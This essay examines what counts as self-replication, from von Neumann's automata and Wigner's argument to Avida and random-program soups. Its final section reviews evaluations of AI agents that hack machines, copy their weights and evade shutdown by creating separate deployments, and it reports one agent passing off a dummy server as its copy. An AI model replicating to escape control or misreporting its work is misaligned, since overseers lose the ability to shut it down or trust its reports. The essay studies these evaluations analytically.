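A descendant must occupy a box of the same size, shape and orientation as its parent's. Doubrovinski says we could admit rotated and reflected copies in the same way, but other cases need more than that. *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) describes a cellular automaton called Outlier, in which the replicators appear to be groups of detached cells that change shape. A single box can hold several detached groups, but a group that changes shape may need a box of a different size, and if the cells of two replicators mingle, no blank border can separate them.

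The definition also requires a division into code and machine, which a strand of RNA that serves as a template lacks. A change anywhere along the strand reappears in its copies, so no substantial part of it is somatic, and the strand does not meet the heritability requirement. The definition, like Langton's criterion, may therefore exclude some of the first replicators.

Some replication by self-inspection may meet all four conditions without a description in a separate language. In Laing's first strategy, an active machine reads its passive twin, and we can treat the passive machine as the code. A defect in the passive machine appears in both new machines, while a defect in the active machine appears in neither, as long as the active machine still works. Each machine is easy to compute from the other, and the passive machine does nothing on its own.

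Doubrovinski considers building the division into the law instead, by labelling each cell state in advance as code or machine. The law must then allow information to multiply only as code. The preprint proves that, in such a grid, the code and the law nearly determine any machine that later appears in two copies. But the labelling doesn't suit von Neumann's grid, because the transmission cell that stands for 1 on the tape is also an ordinary component of the machine.

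We could instead drop the division and keep a version of the agency condition, requiring only that the parent have some part whose removal stops the rest from multiplying. This would still exclude the parity rule, and it would admit a machine that copies all of itself by inspection, provided some part of it is needed for the copying. But we could no longer tell whether a machine was built from a description or copied directly.

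## Whether a replicator has to be an improbable structure

Most arrangements of cells or atoms don't replicate, but that rarity may be a poor test of whether something is a genuine replicator. Today in Science History's *John Neumann* reproduces a passage from von Neumann's last Illinois lecture in which he calls it "a miracle of the first magnitude" that complicated organisms occur at all. He thought self-reproduction made this less of a miracle, because once an accident has produced one organism in a reasonable environment, there will be many. The long odds then apply only to the first one.

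### Wigner's count of equations

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that the known laws of physics make even the first replicator infinitely unlikely. In quantum mechanics, an object's state is a list of numbers called amplitudes, one for each of its possible basic configurations. *Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) describes Wigner's model as having three parts: the parent, the material that will become the offspring, and the material that will become waste. The parent and the offspring each need N amplitudes, and the waste needs R.

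The parent starts in some state v, and its food, which includes everything else, starts in some state w. If the parent replicates, the final state consists of v, a second v and some waste r. The final state has N × N × R amplitudes, and each must have the right value, which gives N²R equations. The unknowns are the N amplitudes of v, the NR amplitudes of w and the R amplitudes of r. With N = 100 and R = 1,000, there are ten million equations and only 101,100 unknowns.

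Wigner didn't know the transformation that takes an organism and its food to the final state, so he treated it as a random draw. A random transformation almost never has a self-reproducing state. Similarly, three random lines in a plane almost never meet at one point, because two coordinates would have to satisfy three equations. Wigner wrote that "it would be a miracle" if the equations for self-reproduction had a solution, according to *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009), but he also found his argument "not truly conclusive".

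The count depends little on copying. Suppose we require only that the process end with two separate objects, each in some definite state, plus waste. The objects no longer have to match the parent or each other, so we gain 2N unknowns. In the example, that makes 101,300 unknowns instead of 101,100, but there are still ten million equations. Nearly all the difficulty arises because a random quantum law leaves the parts entangled, so none has a definite state of its own. Marletto objects that Wigner's reasoning would rule out every specialized construction, not only self-reproduction.

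### Why a random law is a poor guide

Real laws are also very unlike random draws. For example, they are local, meaning that things affect only what is near them. A ring of ten cells with two states each has 1,024 possible configurations, and there are 2^10240 possible laws that assign a next configuration to each one. Only 256 of these laws follow from a rule in which each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours, so the chance of picking one at random is one in 2^10232. Marletto adds that the choice of probabilities over laws is highly arbitrary, and that a law can be untypical without containing the design of any organism.

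Fong, in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?* (1966), replied to Wigner that the real laws allow DNA to replicate reliably through base pairing. Neither of DNA's two strands, A and B, copies itself directly. A serves as a template for a new B, and B for a new A. Base pairing works in both directions, so if A reliably produces B, then B reliably produces A, and both chances are close to 1. Wigner's statistics instead suggest that the chance of one given molecule producing another is a tiny number ε. The route from A to B and back to A would then have a chance of only ε² for each possible B, and the sum over all possible Bs would probably still be tiny.

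Fong credits the intermediary, which he compares to a photographic negative, but the pairing seems more important. Fong replaces Wigner's random draw with this known fact about chemistry. An even simpler counterexample, which Fong attributes to M. Ageno, is a chain reaction of neutrons, which are not improbable structures. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and their number grows exponentially as long as the supply of nuclei lasts.

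Fong also replied that offspring don't have to match their parents in every detail. Many changes to a gene have no visible effect, so many possible offspring are acceptable. This makes replicators more common, but they are still rare if the law is random. Suppose an object has a million possible states and a random law gives each parent two offspring, each in a random state. A parent has one chance in 10^12 of producing two exact copies. If we sort the states into kinds with a thousand members each, a parent has one chance in a million of producing two offspring of its own kind, so we would expect about one of the million possible parents to do so.

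But the offspring will probably be different members of the kind, and each of them also has only one chance in a million. The probability that all thousand members produce offspring of the kind is therefore one in 10^6000. Wigner's argument already covers this possibility. In Marletto's account, Wigner allows the organism to be any member of a small family of states, and finds that the share of laws under which the family reproduces tends to zero as the family becomes a smaller part of all possible states. Inexact copying therefore needs a law under which similar parents behave similarly, which chemistry provides but a random law does not.

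In 1989 John Baez proved a theorem that seems to reverse Wigner's conclusion. Under almost every quantum law, some single state replicates, provided we can choose a special starting state and how to divide the world into parent, offspring and waste. Marletto doesn't accept this as a refutation, because the special starting state can be just as improbable as Wigner's special law. She also thinks copying a single quantum state is too strict a model of life, because it leaves no room for evolution.

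### Laws that contain no design

In her own reply, Marletto asks whether accurate self-reproduction is possible under laws of physics that aren't tailored to it, rather than how probable it is. She uses constructor theory, a proposal to state all laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a factory.

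Under what Marletto calls "no-design laws", ordinary ingredients such as small molecules and light, which exist in effectively unlimited numbers, can carry out only a few simple tasks, with limited accuracy. They can never produce a good constructor for a complicated task by acting on one another. The definition excludes laws that let a bacterium form directly from such ingredients and laws with an interaction designed to copy a bacterium's arrangement of atoms.

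She then argues that an accurate self-reproducer must work as von Neumann's automaton does:

1. Neither the laws nor the ingredients contain a maker of the complicated object. Whatever makes it must follow a recipe whose steps are simple and not specific to that object.
2. Every maker wears out, so something has to renew both the recipe and the machinery that follows it.
3. The recipe can't come from the laws. If it came from a further recipe, that one would need renewing too, and so on without end. The maker must therefore copy the recipe blindly, one unit at a time.
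4. The machinery can be built anew by following the recipe.
5. Copying needs error correction, which is impossible if every value in a continuous range is allowed. The units must therefore come from a discrete set, like the four bases of DNA.

Von Neumann showed that copying a description and building from it is sufficient for replication. Marletto claims that it is also necessary for accurate self-reproduction under no-design laws. Her account doesn't require the first replicators to be accurate, though. Short strands of RNA that copy themselves badly could arise from simple ingredients, and natural selection can begin if each kind leaves at least one viable offspring on average. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the necessity claim and proposes experiments on whether life's persistence depends on physically stored knowledge of this sort.

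The proof relies on wear and error, which the usual cellular automata don't have. Patterns under the parity rule, for example, replicate exactly without a recipe. The case against self-inspection also doesn't rule out Laing's self-inspecting machines. Marletto argues that a three-dimensional scanner couldn't copy a bacterium accurately from simple ingredients, because without a recipe it would have no standard for recognizing errors. But Laing's machines are chains of a few kinds of simple unit, so another machine could copy them unit by unit, just as it would copy a recipe.

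Marletto answers Wigner directly with a quantum model of replication. The recipe is a row of quantum bits. The offspring's bits all start at 0, and a simple operation flips each one whose corresponding parent bit is 1, so they end up matching the parent's. The same operations copy every recipe of that length, so they don't contain the design of any particular one. This copying doesn't violate the theorem that no process can clone an arbitrary quantum state, because the recipes are distinct alternatives, like 0 and 1, rather than mixtures of them.

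The building stage is less convincing as an example of a law without design. In the model's equations, copying happens only when working machinery is present, and each recipe is paired with the machinery it produces. Marletto points out that a sequence of elementary quantum operations can implement the whole transformation. But such sequences can implement any quantum transformation on a finite number of quantum bits, including one tailored to a particular bacterium. Her case therefore depends on the recipe, rather than the law, controlling the order of the operations. The model shows that quantum theory permits this kind of replication, but it doesn't derive the machinery's behaviour from simple forces.

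### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

Ordinary machine tools make things simpler than themselves, whereas organisms make things at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann inferred a threshold of complexity. Automata below it can make only simpler automata, so each line degenerates, but an automaton above it can reproduce itself or make something more complex. He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague.

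The engineers Pierre Kabamba, Patrick Owens and Galip Ulsoy defined the threshold precisely in *The von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2011). They consider machines that turn resources into products, some of which are also machines. They assign each machine a generation rank, which roughly measures how many generations of machines can descend from it. A machine that can't make another machine has the lowest rank. A machine of rank 3 can start a line of at most three further machines, so its offspring has rank 2 at best. Any finite rank therefore falls with every generation, and a line avoids degenerating only if its founder's rank is infinite.

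If there are only finitely many kinds of machine, a long enough line of descent must reach this threshold. With ten kinds, for example, a line of eleven machines must include two of the same kind, and the steps that led from the first to the second can be repeated if the resources are still available. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy also derive a minimum amount of information for a machine at the threshold, and a minimum length for its description in a given language.

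A machine's rank depends on what it can do, not on how many parts it has. A huge machine that builds nothing has the lowest rank, but a single live cell under the parity rule has descendants forever. So the shortest description of a replicator can be very short or very long, depending on the dynamical law. Von Neumann's threshold is real in the sense that lines of descent starting below it die out, but a machine above it need not be large or improbable.

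Inferring the threshold from the smallest known replicator is also risky, because a replicator shows that its complexity is enough under its law, but not that so much is necessary. In *Self-Reproducing Automata and the Origin of Life* (1987), Newman concluded from the complexity of Langton's loop that life is probably designed. Newman reports in *Update on Self-Reproducing Automata* (1989) that Byl designed his much smaller loop in response to the 1987 paper's challenge.

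### Counting the replicators

We can measure rarity exactly if we can test every structure of a given size. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure called functional information in 2003, and Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it further. If M out of N possible structures can perform a function to a required degree, the functional information is

I = −log₂(M/N).

I is 3 bits if one structure in eight works, and about 20 bits if one in a million does. Parts of a structure that don't matter to the function don't affect I, because adding a cell that can take any state multiplies M and N by the same number.

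Christoph Adami's group carried out such a count in Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs are strings of instructions, and there are 26 kinds of instruction. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), Nitash C. G., Thomas LaBar, Arend Hintze and Adami tested every program of eight instructions, the shortest length at which any program replicates. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such programs, and 914 of them are replicators. This is one in about 228 million, so

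I = log₂(26⁸/914) ≈ 27.8 bits.

Specifying one particular program of this length would take 37.6 bits. The figure here is nearly 10 bits lower because any of the 914 will do.

These replicators can be so short because Avida has one instruction that sets aside memory for the offspring, one that copies a single instruction into that memory, and one that splits the offspring off as a new program. Suppose we add a 27th instruction that does all of this for the entire program at once, like the instruction P that we added to Moss's language. Every program that starts with the new instruction replicates, so at least one in 27 programs does. The functional information therefore falls to 4.8 bits or less, even though the 914 original replicators work as before.

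The loops in cellular automata show the same effect. If we know of one replicator among all the ways to fill a given set of cells, the functional information is at most the number of bits needed to pick it out.

| World | Possible structures | Known replicators | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langton's automaton, 10 by 15 cells | 8¹⁵⁰ | at least 1 | at most 450 bits |
| Byl's automaton, 12 cells | 6¹², about 2.2 billion | at least 1 | at most 31 bits |
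| Smallest loop in Reggia and colleagues' series, 5 cells | 6⁵ = 7,776 | at least 1 | at most 13 bits |
| Avida, 8 instructions | 26⁸, about 209 billion | 914 | 27.8 bits |
| Parity rule, any size | all patterns | all except the blank one | close to 0 |

For the loops, these are only upper bounds, because nobody has tested all the other ways to fill the cells. Still, a random five-cell pattern under the last designers' rules has at least a 1 in 7,776 chance of replicating, even though their loop descends from Langton's. The designers made replicators more common by writing rules that suited small loops.

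Functional information also treats all structures as equally likely, but in most surroundings some parts are more common than others, so a count of structures doesn't give the probability that one will form. If an eight-instruction Avida replicator uses only instructions that are four times as common as the average, random assembly produces it 4⁸ = 65,536 times as often as a uniform draw would.

Marletto has a different objection to equating design with improbability. The probabilities of independent things multiply, so two unrelated organs from different organisms are much less probable together than either is alone. They don't look more designed together, whereas two organs that cooperate in the same organism do. She instead measures design by counting the sub-recipes in which almost any slight change would spoil the overall task.

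### Replicators that arise without a designer

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for replicators in soups of random programs, without rewarding any program for copying itself. Their main soup contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. At each interaction, the computer joined two programs end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite any part of itself, including its instructions. The computer then cut the result in half and returned the two programs to the soup.

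At first the programs changed one another with little overall effect. In about 40 percent of runs, replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds of interactions and took over the soup. A program that writes its own text over its partner's leaves two copies of itself, so it spreads without any outside measure of fitness.

Replicators may still have been rare among the initial programs. If they were as rare as in Avida, at one in 228 million, the chance of finding at least one in a soup of 131,072 random programs would be about one in 1,700. The soup has many more chances to produce one because its programs keep rewriting one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained replicators with random mutations turned off, so the programs' interactions produced enough variety by themselves. Each new program consists largely of pieces of earlier ones, so these changes are not independent random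 draws. Functional information measures how rare replicators are among all possible programs, but not how often this process produces them.

The paper also includes a language with very few instructions, in which replicators are possible but never arose in the experiments. As with von Neumann's universal constructor, showing that a replicator can exist doesn't show that any process would produce one. The share of runs that produce replicators therefore depends on the language and how programs interact, as well as on the number of programs.

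One example is the Outlier automaton, a grid of two-state cells whose rule operates on three-by-three blocks. *Rethinking Self-Replication*, by Arend Hintze and Clifford Bohm, reconstructs how patterns in this automaton descend from one another. They ran the rule for 20,000 steps on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, starting from a single small cluster of live cells. For each new live cell, they worked out which live neighbours at the previous step were needed to produce it. The resulting family tree has nearly 32 million entries, each a connected cluster at a particular time and place.

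Hintze and Bohm call a cluster self-replicating if at least two exact copies descend from it and neither copy descends from the other. During the first 10,000 steps, the initial cluster had 433 copies, none of which had copies of its own. The third kind of cluster to appear, which they call c2, occurred 2,439 times, and its line lasted 15 generations.

Four of the first c2's many offspring went on to reproduce. Two took 675 steps to develop and two took 778, but the slower pair had more reproducing descendants. The faster lines spread roughly horizontally and kept running into each other, while the slower ones spread diagonally into open space.

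Tracing descent is more informative for c2 than for the initial cluster. In the Outlier automaton, live cells arise only from live cells, and the initial cluster was alone on the grid, so everything alive later had to descend from it, including its 433 copies. Later copies of c2 could have come from other clusters. In a longer run on an effectively infinite grid, Hintze and Bohm found 205 c2-like replicators after step 5,000, and 18 of them didn't descend from the first c2, apparently because the pattern had arisen again from other material.

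Between one c2 and the next, there is often no single object we can call the replicator. The pattern breaks into separate clusters, which change shape and later contribute to the new c2. Some clusters contribute to more than one offspring. Hintze and Bohm conclude that the replicating entity is the whole process that leads from one c2 to the next. It is hard to assign functional information to such a process, because we could count either the patterns that fit in c2's cells or all arrangements of the clusters that develop from it, and the two counts would generally give different fractions.

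Nobody designed the replicators in this grid, but Yang, who published the rule in 2024, found it by searching through hundreds of thousands of rules for unusual behaviour. The rarity may therefore lie partly in the rule. A small cluster like the initial one soon produces replicators under this rule, but might die out or freeze under a typical one.

### A key written into the law

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* shows how judging replicators by their rarity can lead us to credit the wrong thing. In its example, each object consists of a tape and an L-bit machine, and the law contains one particular L-bit string, the key. An object whose machine matches the key has two offspring with the same tape and machine as itself, and any other object has none.

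With L = 3 and the key 101, one of the eight possible machines replicates. With L = 100, only one machine in about 10³⁰ does, and its functional information is 100 bits, more than three times that of the Avida replicators. Yet the machine doesn't read or build anything, because the law compares it with the key and produces the copy.

The machine's unconditional complexity doesn't help detect this, because most 100-bit keys have no description much shorter than themselves. But given the law, a very short program can find the machine by copying the key from the law. The measure ν from the previous section counts only what the law doesn't supply, so it is close to zero.

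Counting cannot show where the key came from. If we replace the key 101 with 011 and change the machines to match, the new world has the same family trees, number of offspring and fraction of working machines. Offspring still inherit changes to the tape but not changes to the machine. Any measure based only on these counts must therefore have the same value whichever key the law contains.

If the key in this example is drawn at random, a given object has one chance in 2^L of being able to replicate. But every law in the family has a replicator. A particular structure can therefore be very unlikely to replicate even when some structure is certain to be able to. Wigner's stronger claim, that a random law almost never has any replicator, depends on the much larger set of laws he drew from.

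The same machine is a replicator under one law and inert under another, so its functional information depends on the law as well as the machine. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* makes a similar point about molecules. We can't tell from structure alone whether an RNA strand or a protein will function in a cell, because that also depends on the other molecules there and on conditions such as acidity.

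In a harder variant in the preprint, the required machine depends on the object's code instead of being a fixed key. The law computes a string from the code, much as a bank computes check digits from an account number, and copies the object only if its machine equals that string. Working objects are just as rare as before, but finding the right machine now requires knowing the code as well as the law. The measure ν can then be large even though the law does all the copying. The definition of self-reproduction still excludes this case because the code isn't heritable. Almost any change to the code breaks its match with the machine and leaves the object without offspring.

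We can use the rarity of replicators to estimate how long a blind search would take to find one. If the functional information is I bits and all structures are equally likely, the search takes about 2^I draws on average, which is 228 million for Avida's shortest programs. This estimate matters a great deal for the origin of life, provided we also know how structures form in the surroundings and how many form. But the average number of draws is the same for a machine that copies itself through its own intricate steps and an equally rare one that happens to match a key. To tell them apart, we have to look at the law and change parts of the machine.

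## What counts as a copy when an AI agent replicates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as commands to run on a computer, and other software carries them out. Researchers test whether such agents can replicate, mainly because an agent that had spread to many computers would be hard to switch off. But any computer can duplicate a file, much as the parity rule duplicates any pattern. A useful test must therefore specify which parts of the agent the copy must contain and how much of the work the agent must do.

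### The parts of an agent

- **The weights** are the numbers in the language model that training adjusts. They determine how the model responds.
- **The inference program** loads the weights into memory and computes the model's responses.
- **The harness**, or scaffolding, passes text between the model and the computer and carries out the model's commands.
- **The instructions** include the current task and any standing directions.
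- **The stored memory** consists of earlier conversations, results and notes.

Requiring an exact match in all five would be too strict, because an agent's memory changes with every action. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Palisade Research, counts the weights, the harness and the prompt (the text of the instructions). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the software the code needs to run).

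Neither list includes memory. If an agent copies its harness but not its history, the offspring can form memories but has none of its parent's. The offspring then matches the parent as it was when it started, not when it replicates. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn dealt with the same mismatch by comparing parent and offspring at different times.

A very different standard identifies an agent by its character. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, the experimenters took a persona from online communities and adjusted the weights of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to support it. The persona then directed its own replication onto an unadjusted GPT-4o and onto Llama-3.3-70B, a model with different weights. The original had difficulty telling the offspring from itself. This test is fairly weak because a language model might accept many similar characters, but the experiment shows that some researchers count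 an offspring as a copy even when its weights differ from the original's.

### What the evaluations check

The most widely used definition comes from *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2025). It requires an agent to create a running, separate copy with the same functionality on another device. "Separate" means that the copy can run without the original. The researchers gave agents with 32 different models ten trials each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in seven trials.

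To judge a trial, the researchers checked that the model server and the agent program were running on the target, and sent the new agent a greeting. A reply shows that the new agent is running, but not that it functions the same way as the original, since almost any language model can answer a greeting. The replicas may well have been faithful, since the agents had access to their own weights. Comparing the weight files would have shown whether they were.

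In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two models. One succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. In one failed attempt, the agent started a dummy server and passed it off as the copy's model. The paper also reports some runs in which an agent told its replica to replicate and the replica did so. The greeting test doesn't check whether a replica can do this, although the group's concern about replication depends on it.

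RepliBench, which Sid Black and colleagues published in 2025, tests the components of replication separately. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists four areas that the benchmark covers: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a replica on other computers, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. A success rate of 7 percent per attempt would be enough to meet that threshold. Since no agent goes through the whole sequence, the benchmark produces no offspring to compare with a parent.

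*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with separate scales for replication and persistence, each from 0 to 5. On the replication scale, level 0 means copying a file within a folder, level 1 means starting a new process on the same computer, and level 2 means copying to a neighbouring container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Higher levels involve remote machines and networks. Eight models each attempted five tasks that went no higher than level 2 on either scale, and they succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task combinations.

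SOCK's definition requires a functioning, running copy, but two of its tasks require only a copy of the agent's "code or binary", and two others accept a harmless command or script instead of the agent. For models such as GPT-5, which run on their developers' servers, the copied file can't include the weights. The tasks test only one generation of copying. SOCK's overall score is based on speed, low detectability and low resource use, and has no term for how closely the product resembles the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both completed all five tasks, but Flash tied for first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed only two, and Pro came last.

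Zhang and colleagues adopt a strict definition, under which the agent must replicate its weights, code and runtime environment. What they count, however, is new instances of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose management software starts and stops programs on request. The agent runs as one of these instances and has to keep the service working. The evaluation has four milestones:

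1. The agent works out that the service needs attention.
2. It forms the intent to add instances.
3. It adds at least one.
4. It completes the task, for example by bringing an overloaded service back to normal.

In a second setting, an automatic process keeps shutting instances down, and the fourth milestone is to create a separate deployment that this process doesn't control. The evaluation tracks the number and status of the instances, but doesn't compare a new instance's weights with the parent's. The proprietary models ran on servers outside the cluster, so adding an instance didn't copy their weights.

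Air and colleagues' test is closer to the full process. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a model, harness and prompt there. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests. The table gives results for four of the ten models.

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
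| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so the experimenters gave them another model's weights to copy. The highest rate therefore describes an agent copying a different model rather than itself. Success on components also isn't enough for replication. Of the runs without a refusal, the Qwen3.5-122B agents gained full control of the target in 64 percent but produced a working replica in only 19 percent.

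Air and colleagues also tested whether offspring could replicate. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one computer to three others in succession, with no human help after the initial prompt. Each agent passed its own weights, harness and prompt to the next, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, although the targets also differed between steps.

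In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic predicted that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights would follow soon after. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments didn't show self-replication.

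### Five ways to make another agent

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several processes. We can use the earlier distinction between heritable and somatic parts to sort these processes by what the offspring would inherit, which the evaluations don't do.

| What the agent does | What stays the same | What does the copying | Changes to the parent that the offspring inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
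| Copies its own weights and starts them | the weights, and any other files it copies | the agent, using general copying software | changes to the copied files |
| Requests another instance from a hosting service | whatever the service has on file | the hosting service | none, unless they also reach the service's files |
| Copies software that calls the same remote model | the harness, instructions and notes | the agent, for the software only | changes to the copied software and notes |
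| Copies a different model | perhaps the harness and instructions | the agent, using general copying software | changes to the harness and instructions, but not to its weights |
| Trains a successor | the training recipe and some knowledge | a training program | changes to the recipe, and some changes to knowledge |

An agent that copies its own weights resembles von Neumann's automaton, with the weight file as the tape. The copying software duplicates the file without interpreting it, and the inference program then reads the duplicate to run the offspring. If somebody alters the file after the parent has loaded it, the offspring has the alteration but the running parent doesn't. If somebody instead alters only the weights in the parent's working memory, the offspring gets the original ones. The file is therefore heritable and the running model is somatic, although both normally contain the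 same numbers.

An AI agent's weight file only partly resembles von Neumann's tape, which describes the constructor and the copier. The weight file doesn't describe the inference program or the copying software, so the agent has to copy those separately or find them on the target machine.

In a minority of successful runs, Air and colleagues' agents downloaded the weights from a public repository instead of copying them from the parent's computer. If the repository holds the parent's own model, downloading produces the same offspring as direct copying. But if somebody had altered the parent's file, only direct copying would pass on the alteration. Doubrovinski's independence condition doesn't distinguish between the two methods. Both fail it if the repository is part of the environment, because the environment then already contains the offspring's weights.

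In the manuscript *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that agents that copy their weight files exactly can't evolve, because their copies don't vary. Hintze also tested small models whose programs changed some weights at random while copying them. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out. In 12 others, a mutation switched off the step that changed the weights, so evolution stopped.

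But an agent can pass on more than weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in Anthropic's tests, agents left prompts, code and notes for their successors. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate rose from 45 percent to 84 percent by the fifth generation. Because notes can improve from one generation to the next, there can be inherited variation even when the weights are copied exactly. The offspring inherit what their parents learned, as the offspring of Laing's self-inspecting machines would. For this to be natural selection, some agents would also have to leave more offspring than others because of their notes.

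When an agent requests another instance from a hosting service, it contributes very little to the copy. The request can be just a number of instances, and the service starts each one from a specification it already has. If a person or an automatic scaling program sent the request instead, the instances would still multiply, so this process fails the removal test. An agent that creates a separate deployment for itself may contribute more, depending on how much of the specification it has to supply.

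When an agent that calls a remote model copies its own software, the parent and offspring share one set of weights. If the model's owner changes the weights, both agents change at once, so the offspring doesn't inherit the change from its parent. Pan and colleagues chose mainly models that could run locally for this reason. If OpenAI shut down the server running a shared model, the original and the copy would both stop. Critics raise the same objection to Anthropic's tests. The objection is strong if the self includes the weights, but if the self is the harness, instructions and notes, the agent has replicated and the remote model is part of its environment.

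An agent that copies a different model acts as a constructor but doesn't reproduce itself. Claude Opus 4.6 can set up a Qwen agent, which may then set up another like itself, so a line of replicators can begin with a parent that isn't one of them. Changing Claude's weights might change its chance of success, but the new agent would still have the same Qwen weights. Pan and colleagues point out that agents in earlier evaluations by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also installed other models. Those evaluations tested skills needed for replication, but the agents didn't produce copies of themselves.

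Training a successor is the only one of the five processes that builds the model's weights from scratch. In Hintze's simplest version, a small language model outputs a text in response to a fixed phrase. Software outside the model runs the text as a program, which trains a new model to output the same text. Like von Neumann's tape, the text serves both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The new model starts with random weights, so the parent's weights affect it only through the text they produce.

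Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 texts from each model. In each set of 20, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and the rest contained errors that stopped them from working. In a version with non-functional comments added, one error changed "ever" to "evs." and the text still worked. All 20 texts from the model trained on that text had the same error.

Larger models contain far more knowledge than such a text can hold. Hintze trained an untrained network, the offspring, on the output of a parent model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. After two billion tokens (fragments of text), the offspring could reproduce the training recipe almost perfectly, but on standard tests its margin over chance was only about a third of the parent's. It retained more of the facts in which the parent had the highest confidence, so its chance of inheriting a change to the parent's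 knowledge probably depends on how strongly the parent encodes that change.

### Whether the host's help makes it trivial

Some experts think the word "replication" makes these results sound more remarkable than they are. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are programs that spread themselves from computer to computer, have existed for decades. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also considers the threat less novel than it seems. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne observes in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that blades and telephones have also "replicated", with people copying them.

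Hintze replies, much as Kemeny had argued, that no known organism builds itself without help either. This is a good answer to anyone who requires complete independence, but it doesn't distinguish a virus from a photocopied page. To tell them apart, we have to look at what the host would do without the parent.

By that test, an agent that copies its own weights isn't trivial. The target computer supplies hardware and general software, but the weight file stays where it is until the agent copies it. How much the agent contributes depends on the targets. If they are known in advance, a short script could do the same copying, so the agent's simplest productive substitute would be simple and Doubrovinski's measure ν would be small. On unfamiliar targets, a script would need to anticipate many more situations. Anthropic stresses this difference from ordinary malware. In its tests, a model with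 nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

For people worried about losing control of AI, the number of working copies matters more than what made them. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers, and then nobody could shut it down. On this view, an agent that installs a different model can be as dangerous as one that copies itself. Copies that depend on one remote model are easier to stop because its owner can cut them all off.

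The experiments leave much of this risk unmeasured. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate and gave them the address of a target with a single weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted by Futurism, compares such test environments to "soft jelly". Each target also needed enough graphics memory to run the model and, for Qwen3.5-122B, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable computers with suitable hardware.

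Success rates don't give a growth rate either. A population of agents grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one working offspring before somebody stops it. At a 33 percent success rate, an agent needs at least four attempts to exceed that average, and at 6 percent it needs about 17.

We can't tell from an agent's ability to replicate whether it will replicate too much. Zhang and colleagues found that agents running Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added instances in all ten trials of the overload task, but only the Qwen agent added more than the task required, and it did so every time. When an automatic process was shutting instances down, the Claude agent exceeded the requirement in 90 percent of trials and the Qwen agent in none. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although success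 on its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved replication from the capabilities that can delay a release to a research category.

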